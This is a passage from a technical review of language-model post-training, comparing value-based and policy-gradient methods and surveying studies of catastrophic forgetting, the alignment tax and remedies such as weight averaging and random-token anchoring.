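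A method that preserves the base model's dispositions can preserve bad ones too. Here, the shortcut remains in the frozen weights, and the system would return to it without the value network. Value guidance could overcome the shortcut without favoring an unlikely action, because the base model already chose the right arm 20% of the time on five-arm graphs. Always choosing that arm requires a KL divergence from the base model of only log 5, or about 1.6 nats.

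Zhou and colleagues suggest that policy-based training failed because a transformer has difficulty unlearning the shortcut. Several other explanations are possible:

A lack of successful examples cannot explain the failures in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The base model found the correct path in at least a fifth of its attempts, and DPO and RPO received correct paths directly. Other papers study exploration on star graphs. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) treats them as a hard exploration problem because one wrong node reduces the reward to zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies graphs with ten arms of length ten, on which existing methods fail.

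The value network is separate from the policy, so it may never have had the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues do not report the network's starting weights. Starting the value network from the shortcut model and training a fresh policy on the same data would show whether the advantage comes from learning values or from avoiding the old weights.

The value network has an easier task than the policy because it can check one arm at a time, while the policy has to find the right arm among several. The value network also learns a separate label for each partial path, so it must judge the first node without the rest of the path. DPO can instead lower the probability of a wrong path at its last node, which visibly differs from the goal, and leave the first choice random. This does not explain REINFORCE's results, because its reward also applies to the first choice.

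**Training settings.** REINFORCE used a learning rate ten times lower than the other methods. A wider search over settings might have changed its result.

Studies of the original training suggest that whether a model learns the task depends partly on what it is trained to predict. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models trained on ordinary next-token prediction stayed at 50% on two-arm graphs, while models trained to predict several tokens at once succeeded. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) found that a standard transformer can learn the task perfectly if it is also trained to predict the graph description, though this takes a lot of data. Both results make the easier-task explanation more plausible, but neither paper tested whether fine-tuning can remove a shortcut the model already has.

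Policy gradients can correct other faulty solutions, so the failure of REINFORCE on star graphs is not a general limit of the method. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths in a fixed graph. Supervised training taught it which nodes tended to occur together, but it learned some rare connections poorly. Policy gradient and Q-learning both captured the connections better, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to exploration. Their model could store its one graph in its weights, whereas a star-graph model must read a new graph in every prompt.

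### Errors in the values and time to generate

How well guidance works depends on how accurate the value network is. When Han and colleagues increased the network's training data from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, its squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the reward of the guided system rose from 0.29 to 0.41. Mudgal and colleagues' value networks picked the human-preferred reply 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model whose scores they were trained on.

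Han and colleagues first tried a network that scored all 32,000 tokens at once, but rare tokens seldom appeared in its training data, so it could give them arbitrary values. Scoring only the tokens that the base model ranked highest helped a lot. Results were similar with up to 2,000 candidates and worse with more. This is direct evidence that unreliable values for unlikely tokens can harm a language model, even when the policy includes the base model's probabilities.

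Q♯ is sensitive to errors in small success probabilities because it depends on the ratio between them. If the network estimates a token's chance of success at 1% when it is really 0.1%, Q♯ makes the token almost ten times too likely at β = 0.1. The same error makes the token only about 9% too likely under Controlled Decoding.

Scoring candidates also takes extra compute for every answer. Han and colleagues score 20 tokens per step and give all others the average value of those 20. By their formula, this takes 21 times the compute of the base model alone if the value network is the same size as the base model. A value network one-seventieth of that size would add about 29%. With 20 candidates, their system performed about as well as generating 128 complete answers and keeping the best, and was about 4.4 times faster.

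Zhou and colleagues also score 20 candidates, but process them together in one additional pass through the value network. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) likewise scores only the base model's top candidates. Scoring only the top candidates saves time and limits unusual tokens, but it prevents the system from promoting a good token that the base model ranks too low.

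### Taking decisions away from the model

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, keep the model's weights fixed but make most decisions without using its probabilities. Their Bellman language model wraps a controller around an ordinary language model. Simple rules reduce each conversation to a few facts, such as the customer's problem and which checks remain. The method uses past conversations to estimate the cost and result of each possible move, then calculates the policy with the lowest expected cost. The controller follows that policy and calls the language model only when the facts do not determine what to send or when the situation is new.

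On a simulated telephone-support benchmark, adding the controller raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 29% to 96% and cut model calls by 93%. The controller alone solved 79% of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96% by itself, and with the controller it solved two more tasks with about 98% fewer calls.

Qwen mostly failed by handing customers to a human while there were still checks to try. The controller overrides this behavior without training it away. It would also override useful behavior, such as responding to a detail that the rules ignore, because the model makes no decisions on the turns the controller handles. But the controller can choose only from a short list of moves, so it cannot produce arbitrary text as a greedy policy over a whole vocabulary could.

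The method depends on recurring decisions. It helped little with fixing bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, where most of the work is writing new code, which the language model still has to do.

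## Experiments on what predicts forgetting

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The experiments on KLQ and ShiQ measured distance from the base model only on prompts like those in training, so they don't show whether a model that changes little on those prompts also loses little on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this for policy gradients and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and found that distance from the base model on the new task predicted losses on old ones. Later studies have mostly found that policy gradients cause less forgetting than SFT, but researchers disagree about why.

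### One new task and six older abilities

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, using the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT example answers came from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

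The older abilities were common-sense reasoning (HellaSwag and Winogrande), resistance to popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), academic knowledge (MMLU), following instructions (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval). Training harder can cause more forgetting with either method, so comparing one run of each would not show reliably which method forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes, then compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of accuracy on the new task. As accuracy rose, the older scores barely changed under GRPO but fell under SFT. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in the older scores.

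Another experiment repeated the comparison with OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model learned to pick up a can in a simulator, and the test of forgetting was how well it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning used REINFORCE instead of GRPO, and SFT trained the model to imitate successful attempts by another robot model. Reinforcement learning again preserved more of the older ability.

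To check whether the lower scores merely reflected a changed answer format, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means that the same paragraphs remain close to each other, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both had reached similar accuracy on the new task. Increasing the model size from 3 to 7 and 14 billion parameters did not remove the trade-off that SFT produced on the chemistry questions.

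### A toy task with many right answers

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many more training runs than is practical with large models, so they built a small network to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. They pretrained the network on 500 digit images and 500 images of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

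Because each image has several correct labels, SFT can aim at very different solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues tried three sets of labels:

- Every even digit is labelled 0 and every odd digit 1.
- Even digits are labelled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5.
- The labels follow the base model's own probabilities after removing the wrong answers.

The last set is the filtered distribution from the closest-solution theorem, which has the minimum reverse KL. If the base model divides its probability equally among the five correct digits, always answering 0 adds 1.6 nats to that minimum, and choosing between 0 and 4 adds 0.9.

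On the digit task, with about 500 measurements for each method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against forward KL. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how much the weights had changed reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the internal activations about 0.5. In the language models, the fit with forward KL was weaker but still substantial, with an R² of 0.71.

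They also tested whether reinforcement learning protects old knowledge by changing few weights. Most weights appeared unchanged at first, but this was because the bfloat16 number format rounds away very small updates. Training in a more precise format gave the same performance and changed weights throughout the network.

SFT on the filtered labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning retained as much as that network did. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the final distribution than on the algorithm that produced it, so a value-based method that ends close to its base model may also forget little. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that training steps with a larger KL change aligned more closely with the direction that damages clothing recognition. They do not know why a large change on one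 task disrupts another.

### On-policy data or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could each affect retention. It trains on the current model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task with four methods:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
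| Fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO trains a model to prefer correct answers over wrong ones from a fixed set of pairs. REINFORCE retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The two on-policy methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, also reached the same accuracy as the others with a smaller KL divergence. At least on this task, forgetting depended on the source of the answers rather than the use of negative examples. But the fixed answers came from other models, so the test does not show whether the harm came from using unfamiliar answers or from not refreshing them during training.

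In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues compared these possibilities. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average loss in performance on tasks outside training, including two sets of safety tests. The table shows this loss for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative number is an improvement. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

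| Training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

SFT on Countdown reduced the same model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, from 41.6% to zero. After GRPO, the win rate was 42.0%.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the larger model's answers with correct answers from the initial model itself, but the models still forgot severely. They forgot little or nothing when trained on new answers generated at the start of every epoch (a pass through the training prompts). The same was true when they trained on answers recorded during a GRPO run, although they forgot slightly more than under GRPO itself. Data can therefore be somewhat out of date without causing much forgetting, which matters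 for Q-learning because it often reuses stored samples.

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports a similar use of older data. When a model starts a new task, the method adds some of the model's earlier high-reward answers to the SFT data, which keeps the KL divergence smaller. Using low-reward answers from the same pool gave worse retention than ordinary replay, so replaying familiar text was not enough to produce the benefit.

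### A nearby target can still lead far away

The failed attempt with the base model's answers is hard to reconcile with the toy experiment. In the toy task, SFT on ideal labels gave the best retention, and for a language model one would create such labels by sampling from the base model and keeping the correct answers.

The KL measurements suggest that this kind of SFT caused forgetting because it moved the model far from the base model, even though the training data were close to it. On Countdown, Llama 3.2 1B had a forward KL of 797 after this SFT, compared with 71 after GRPO. Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt and repeated them for two epochs, so the network may have learned the wording of those answers too strongly. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy even with more epochs. Likewise, a value-based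 method whose formula has its optimum near the base model is not guaranteed to reach that optimum.

Chen and colleagues also found that KL predicted forgetting less reliably than Shenfeld and colleagues had reported. The correlation between KL and forgetting across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, which gives an R² of 0.27, compared with the R² of 0.71. The comparison is not exact, because the 0.27 comes from a straight-line fit and the 0.71 from a curve.

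Much of this weakness comes from combining different tasks. KL values run into the hundreds on Countdown but stay below 50 on MMLU. Within a single task, the correlation recalculated from the 18 published measurements is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation is based on only six models, and much of the pattern comes from the gap between GRPO and SFT. KL was poor at ranking the two versions of SFT, since the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of six comparisons.

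KL also has no fixed relationship to forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown despite a KL of 71, while a Qwen model lost 14 points after SFT on MMLU with a KL of only 3. So KL can help compare two methods on the same task, but we can't tell from a KL value alone how much a model has forgotten.

Chen and colleagues use a simplified simulation to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. The ideal policy has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT minimises a KL divergence averaged over the ideal policy's outputs, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning averages it over the trained model's outputs. If the trained policy can form only one peak, reinforcement learning loses slightly more of the old knowledge than SFT, 70% against 64%. If the policy starts with two peaks, reinforcement learning moves one towards the new task and largely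 preserves the other, while SFT loses 12% of the old peak. Reinforcement learning also begins to forget when the new task is far enough away. A value-based method that makes distant answers easier to reach could therefore forget more often, although the simulation did not include one.

### Updates only where the reward differs

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, propose another cause. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in succession. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. Another policy-gradient method, ReMax, lowered the score on the same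 test by 12.1 points, so on-policy data did not protect the model in every case.

Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's retention to selective updates. GRPO's reward signal vanishes when all sampled answers to a prompt score the same, whereas SFT trains the model towards the supplied answer whether it can already solve the problem or is far from solving it. Removing the KL penalty barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks, although training became unstable and needed restarts. However, it lowered performance on a test of whether the model reports objects that are not in an image, where the score fell from 86.6% before training to 74.2% when the model reasoned before answering.

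Their evidence for selective updates is indirect. One experiment showed that prompts the model never solves make training unstable, but it measured accuracy on the training task, not forgetting. When they removed such prompts in advance, the average fall from the best scores grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points, even though those prompts had provided little reward signal. One possible reason is that the KL penalty still acts on prompts without a reward signal, so removing them also removes some of the pressure to stay close to the reference model.

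Chen and colleagues take their REINFORCE results as evidence that GRPO's advantage estimate is not why it forgets little. REINFORCE without such an estimate learned less, but it also forgot little in most cases. This does not rule out selective updates in general, because the REINFORCE update also averages to zero when all rewards are equal and the answers come from the current model. So on-policy sampling and selective updates are partly the same explanation, and neither holds when a policy gradient trains on old answers without correcting for their source.

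Value-based losses differ in whether they leave the base model unchanged when the reward is zero everywhere. ShiQ's loss does, but the unshifted version does not.

### How much the learning rate explains

Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning. Because the losses differ, the learning rates do not directly show how much each method changes the model, but the tenfold gap makes the comparison harder to interpret.

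Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, used distillation to isolate the effect of the learning rate. In distillation, a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either model can generate the text on which they are compared, while everything else stays the same. The KL divergence in the loss compares the student with the teacher, not with the base model. The researchers varied the direction of this divergence and the source of the text independently, and trained each combination at two learning rates with three random seeds.

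Eight-billion-parameter Llama teachers were distilled into one-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the training text came from the teacher made much less difference. In a finer learning-rate sweep on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison at the same rate.

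Forgetting was also unnecessary for good results. With KL averaged over the teacher's outputs, students reached an average accuracy of 71% to 73% on the training tasks at either learning rate and with either source of text. At the lower rate, they did so with almost no forgetting.

These results weaken the claim that on-policy data protect old abilities by themselves, but they do not overturn the earlier comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT at five learning rates, including 1 × 10⁻⁵, and compared only the best trade-offs. Distillation provides a much richer signal than SFT, because the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of one chosen token. The teachers belonged to the same model family as their students, and no student had more than 1.5 billion parameters. The learning rate could also affect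 forgetting by changing how far the model moves from the base model, which would make the two findings consistent.

On-policy text did help in other ways. It improved results on a harder version of Countdown, although this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. It also affected which language students answered in. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students that trained on their own text with KL averaged over their own outputs mostly continued to answer in English, while students in the other three conditions switched almost completely to Spanish. Benchmark scores alone could fail to reveal such a change.

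### Similar drift, different retention

In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) argues that forgetting depends on which texts training acts on, as well as on the overall amount of drift. In a small study, Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B to solve GSM8K problems and tested its older abilities with TruthfulQA and part of MMLU. Nie deliberately damaged one model with aggressive SFT, then used it as a teacher for a fresh student. The student wrote the beginning of each answer and learned from the teacher's continuation.

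| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Drift | Share of older scores retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8% | – | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 0.0096 | 1.00 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0% | 0.0109 | 0.83 |
| Student of the damaged teacher | 46.6% | 0.0109 | 0.95 |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 0.0110 | 0.99 |

The bottom three models drifted almost equally far but retained very different amounts. The student did better than its teacher on every test. Nie suggests that the teacher's feedback on the student's text was still useful, even though the teacher's own answers tended to go wrong.

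The comparison does not directly contradict the KL results, because Nie measured drift by comparing the words in generated texts. Two models can be equally far from the base model by this measure but have very different KL divergences. Aggressive SFT also used an unusually high learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the runs differed in more than the source of their training text. The mild SFT run caused no measurable forgetting, which again shows that training on a fixed dataset does not always cause it.

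### When the model teaches itself

Self-distillation tests more clearly whether on-policy data are enough. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model writes an answer and then trains towards the token probabilities it would have given if it had seen extra information, such as feedback on the attempt. After training on programming problems, this method had a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO.

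Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in succession. Self-distillation learned faster at first, scoring 56.4% on competition mathematics to GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to where it began, and it scored only 9.9% on tool use. A version that continuously updated the teacher collapsed after the third task. GRPO finished above the base model in every category.

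Both methods trained the model on its own answers, so on-policy data cannot explain the difference. GRPO's target depends only on whether an answer succeeds, while a self-teacher's target also favours particular wording, formatting and reasoning steps.

Wang and colleagues calculate the effect of these extra preferences on distance from the base model. Take any policy P that succeeds with probability α, and let Q be the closest policy to the base model with the same success rate. Q keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones, so the ratio of Q to the base model depends only on whether an answer is correct. This gives

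KL(P‖π_base) = KL(Q‖π_base) + KL(P‖Q)

The first term on the right is the smallest possible distance for that success rate. The second is the excess, which Wang and colleagues write as a sum over tokens. In the earlier example, the base model gives the correct answers A and B probabilities of 30% and 10%. At 99% accuracy, the minimum distance is 0.86. If a teacher leads the model to write B 99% of the time and the wrong answer 1% of the time, the total distance is 2.23 and the excess is 1.37.

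Wang and colleagues derived this result for self-distillation, but the equation does not depend on how P was trained, so it can be used to compare value-based and policy-gradient methods with pass-or-fail rewards. A base-weighted Boltzmann policy with exact values has no excess, while a greedy policy that settles on B has an excess of 1.39. But the excess is a distance on the training task, and it predicts forgetting on other tasks only to the extent that KL does.

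It also does not indicate which abilities will suffer. Wang and colleagues found that, after self-distillation in a single field, models lost the most on tasks moderately different from the training task and mostly improved on very similar and very different ones. A retention test that included only distant subjects could miss most of the damage.

### Three differences that usually come together

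None of these experiments trained a numerical Q-function. Shenfeld and colleagues say explicitly that they did not study online off-policy algorithms, which collect new data during training but also learn from older data, as DQN does. A comparison between DQN and PPO would change at least three things:

- the loss, which can fit action values or adjust the policy directly;
- the data, which can be fresh samples from the current model or come from another source;
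- the tie to the base model, which can be present or absent.

Some studies change one of these while keeping the others mostly fixed. The table includes earlier value-based experiments because only those use a loss that fits action values.

| What changed | Setting | Result | Test of older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | KLQ and PPO, both on-policy with a KL penalty | Similar reward at similar KL | None |
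| Data | Policy losses without a KL penalty, Shenfeld and colleagues | On-policy training forgot less | Six benchmarks |
| Data | Distillation, Piskorz and colleagues | Little difference in forgetting | Seven benchmarks |
| Data | Action values in words, Hong and colleagues | Similar scores with fresh and half-replayed data | Related task only |
| Tie | GRPO with and without a KL penalty, Chen and colleagues | Similar forgetting in most settings | Several tasks |
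| Tie | Q-learning chatbots with the ordinary maximum | Fluency of 3.24 with a KL penalty and 2.36 without | Conversation quality only |

Of the comparisons here, only KLQ against PPO isolates the effect of the loss in a language model, and it gives no evidence that learning action values moves the model further from its pretrained state.

Hong and colleagues come closest to varying the age of the data for a value-based method. They trained two versions of their natural-language actor-critic on retail tasks. One used only fresh samples, and the other drew half of each batch from a store of earlier samples. With QwQ-32B, the version with stored samples completed 58% of held-out retail tasks, and the fresh-only version completed 56%. On airline tasks, which were absent from training, they scored 41% and 43% respectively. Stale data therefore caused no large loss on this related task. But the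 method stores values as text and updates its policy by imitation, and they stopped training before its usual collapse, so the result may not carry over to ordinary Q-learning.

The effect of the KL penalty seems to depend on the method. It made little difference to forgetting in most of the GRPO experiments, perhaps because GRPO already stayed close to the base model. It greatly improved fluency in the Q-learning chatbots, which learned from a fixed dataset of other chatbots' conversations. This would fit if on-policy sampling keeps a model close to the base model in a way that value-based training on old data does not, but the two groups of experiments used very different models and tests.

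The methods can also differ in how many weights they train. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that on-policy reinforcement learning, large-scale pretraining and LoRA were all critical to preventing forgetting in robot models that process images and text. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Comparing a policy whose weights are all trained with a value-based method that trains only a small added network would therefore not separate the effect of this difference from the effects of the other three.

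### What this predicts for action values

Off-policy data should affect Q-learning differently from SFT. SFT trains the model to imitate the dataset's answers, so if the dataset contains only answer B, the model learns to write B. Q-learning uses the data to estimate how good each answer is. If A and B both earn a reward of 1 in the dataset, a base-weighted policy can keep A three times as likely as B, whoever wrote the answers.

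Q-learning can go wrong when data is missing. Suppose the dataset contains B but not A, and the network wrongly gives A a value of 0. At β = 0.1, the base-weighted policy then writes B more than 99.9% of the time, almost the same result as SFT. Fresh samples from the base model would include A about 30% of the time and soon correct the mistake. Some value-based losses, such as the one in conservative Q-learning, also involve some imitation, so they could share more of SFT's problem.

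Forward KL is infinite for a greedy policy wherever the base model was uncertain, so the curve that Shenfeld and colleagues found cannot rank greedy policies. Even the ideal labels in the toy task would give an infinite value if a network learned them perfectly, because the base model sometimes chose a wrong digit. The measured values were finite only because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. Reverse KL stays finite in these cases and predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy task, but nobody has tested the relationship on models trained with Q-learning.

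The most direct test would repeat the comparison between KLQ and PPO and measure retention on the six benchmarks used by Shenfeld and colleagues. Both methods already start from the same model and train on their own answers, so a difference in retention at equal reward would point to the loss as the cause. Replacing part of KLQ's data with older answers would then show the effect of off-policy learning, and lowering β would show how much the KL penalty against the base model contributes. Each version would need to be tested over its own range of learning rates, because one badly chosen rate could cause more forgetting than the change in loss, data or β.

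## Skills that policy-gradient training still loses

Policy-gradient training usually damages a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, but the damage can still be large. The training can weaken skills unrelated to its task, and it can make the model fail training problems that it solved earlier.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

The alignment tax is the fall in a model's general abilities caused by training it to behave as developers want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured it in InstructGPT, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on example answers written by people, then used PPO to maximise the score from a reward model trained on human rankings. Human judges strongly preferred the result to GPT-3, but PPO lowered the scores on several older benchmarks. The table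 shows the largest model's scores when each prompt included a few worked examples. Higher is better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

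The SFT column is only a rough guide to PPO's starting point, because PPO began from a separate supervised model that Ouyang and colleagues trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

The last column shows their remedy, PPO-ptx. It combines the PPO updates with updates that make the model better at predicting text from GPT-3's pretraining data:

reward − KL penalty + γ · E_pretraining[log π(x)]

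A weight of γ = 27.8 worked for all three model sizes and recovered most of the losses, although the extra text doubled the training time.

Increasing the KL penalty worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, 100 times the default, on their smallest model (1.3 billion parameters). Scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to training prompts, so it does little to control how the model translates French, for example. Pretraining text covers far more of what the model could do before.

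Mixing pretraining text into PPO, as PPO-ptx does, can also undo some of PPO's gains in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 19% of the time. PPO raised this to 52%, but PPO-ptx raised it only to 29%. The largest model lost much less of its improvement, scoring 75% with PPO and 69% with PPO-ptx.

### Averaging old and new weights

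Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B. In their main experiments, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, trained on the one with the highest reward, and repeated the process. This is supervised training on filtered answers, not an ordinary policy gradient, but they also ran tests with PPO.

One study plotted reward against benchmark scores to show how much ability the model lost with each method at a given reward. As training raised the reward, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

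The best remedy was usually to average the weights from before and after reward training:

θ_average = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new

A developer can try several values of α after training without another run. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which gives the old weights four times as much influence as the new ones. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on weight changes. With PPO, it also did much better than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With weaker penalties, PPO collapsed before it reached its highest reward.

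"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" suggests that averaging the weights of a model before and after RLHF works because the two networks detect partly different features of the text, so the combined network is less likely to miss something. This should help most in the early layers, where different tasks need similar features. In the paper's experiments, averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The paper's proof covers a classifier much simpler than a language model.

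Lin and colleagues also tried replaying pretraining text, as in InstructGPT. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. The replayed text was still well under 1% of the 1.2-trillion-token pretraining set, so it may have included few examples of some skills.

Weight averaging does not depend on how the new weights were trained, so a developer could also use it after value-based training of a language model. A newly added value head would need separate treatment because it has no old weights to average with.

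### Large losses hidden by a flat average

In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses on individual benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-VL image-and-text models with two, four and eight billion parameters. Each run used policy gradients on a single type of task: navigation, questions from medical books, or puzzles. They chose recent tasks that pretraining was less likely to have covered. After training, they measured ten scores on other tasks.

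In the worst GRPO run, the two-billion-parameter model reached 99.8% accuracy on the medical questions, but its score for counting objects in images fell by 67% from its starting level. Its reasoning was still fluent but no longer matched the image. The model sometimes described objects that were not there or stopped checking its count.

Average scores stayed flat because the same runs improved science and reasoning. If one of ten scores falls by 67% and the other nine each rise by 7.5%, the average barely changes. Kumar and colleagues therefore use a worst-k curve, which sorts the benchmarks from the largest loss to the largest gain and averages the first k changes:

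Δ_k = (1/k) · (sum of the k lowest relative changes)

For example, if four scores change by −60%, −10%, +30% and +40%, the curve's values are −60%, −35%, −13% and 0%. The first value is the worst loss, and the last is the average of all four changes.

A KL penalty on the training prompts did not reliably prevent these losses, and GRPO with this penalty still lost 36% on one benchmark. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that were important for earlier data, lost 94% in its worst run. This method estimates each weight's importance once, before training, and Kumar and colleagues found that the estimates soon became unreliable as the weights changed.

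### Why random text can protect a skill

Their remedy, content-free anchoring, compares the old and new models on random tokens. Before training, the original model reads 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. At each position, the method stores the average embedding of the model's predicted next token, where an embedding is the vector that represents a token inside the network. During training, it adds the penalty

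λ · w · ‖Σ_v π(v) · e_v − Σ_v π_base(v) · e_v‖²

Here e_v is the embedding of token v, scaled by a constant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight w is largest where the original model split its probability among a few plausible tokens. Because the penalty compares embeddings, it is smaller for a switch to a similar word than for a switch to an unrelated one.

Random text contains no counting problems, but the model processes it with many of the same weights it uses to count. If training changes those weights, the model's predictions for the random text usually change too. The penalty pushes those predictions back toward their original values, which limits the damage to counting.

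Kumar and colleagues define a transfer coefficient κ, which compares how strongly training can affect a skill with how strongly it affects the anchor predictions. For small changes, an anchor loss of ε limits the drift on that skill to κε. If training can change the skill without changing any anchor prediction, κ is infinite and the anchor loss does not limit the drift.

This also explains how real examples can do worse than random ones. A set of documents may strongly protect a model's reading but miss changes that affect how it interprets diagrams. In one test, anchors made from real images and text preserved the ability to read text in images but not to interpret diagrams. Random anchors needed more examples to work well. They did worse than real ones with 320 sequences, about as well with 640, and better on the most damaged benchmark with larger sets.

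Across three model sizes and three training tasks, the largest loss with random anchors was 9.1%. In two other families of image-and-text models, the method reduced the worst losses from 43% to about 5% and from 48% to about 4%. Most settings had only one training run, although three repeated runs in one setting led to the same conclusions.

Random anchors are not enough to protect an old skill when the new task requires different outputs for similar inputs. Protecting the skill then requires examples that show which outputs to keep. Policy gradients caused far less forgetting in the four text-only models that Kumar and colleagues tested, so the 67% loss is not typical of language models.

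### Losing problems from the training set

Training on a narrow task cannot explain why a model gets worse at problems from that same task. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied this kind of forgetting by drawing problems at random from a fixed dataset. The dataset stays the same, but the problems that affect training change as the model does, because GRPO gets no signal from problems the model always solves or always fails. The answers the model learns from also change.

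Once the model reliably solves a problem, updates on other problems change the same weights and can make its solution less likely. The problem soon provides a training signal again if the success rate falls to 50%, but at 0.1%, only 1.6% of 16-answer groups include a success, so the model may never relearn the solution.

Shen and colleagues split the change in accuracy into two parts. The attained gain is the rise from a problem's initial success rate to its highest rate so far, and the unrecovered loss is the fall from that peak to the current rate. If the success rate on a problem goes from 20% to 70% and then to 40%, the gain is 50 points, the loss is 30 points and the overall improvement is 20 points.

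One experiment tested whether the order of training examples matters. Answers that scored above average were saved during GRPO runs, and two fresh copies of the initial model were then trained on them with supervised learning, one in the original order and one in random order. The test was repeated in six combinations of model and task.

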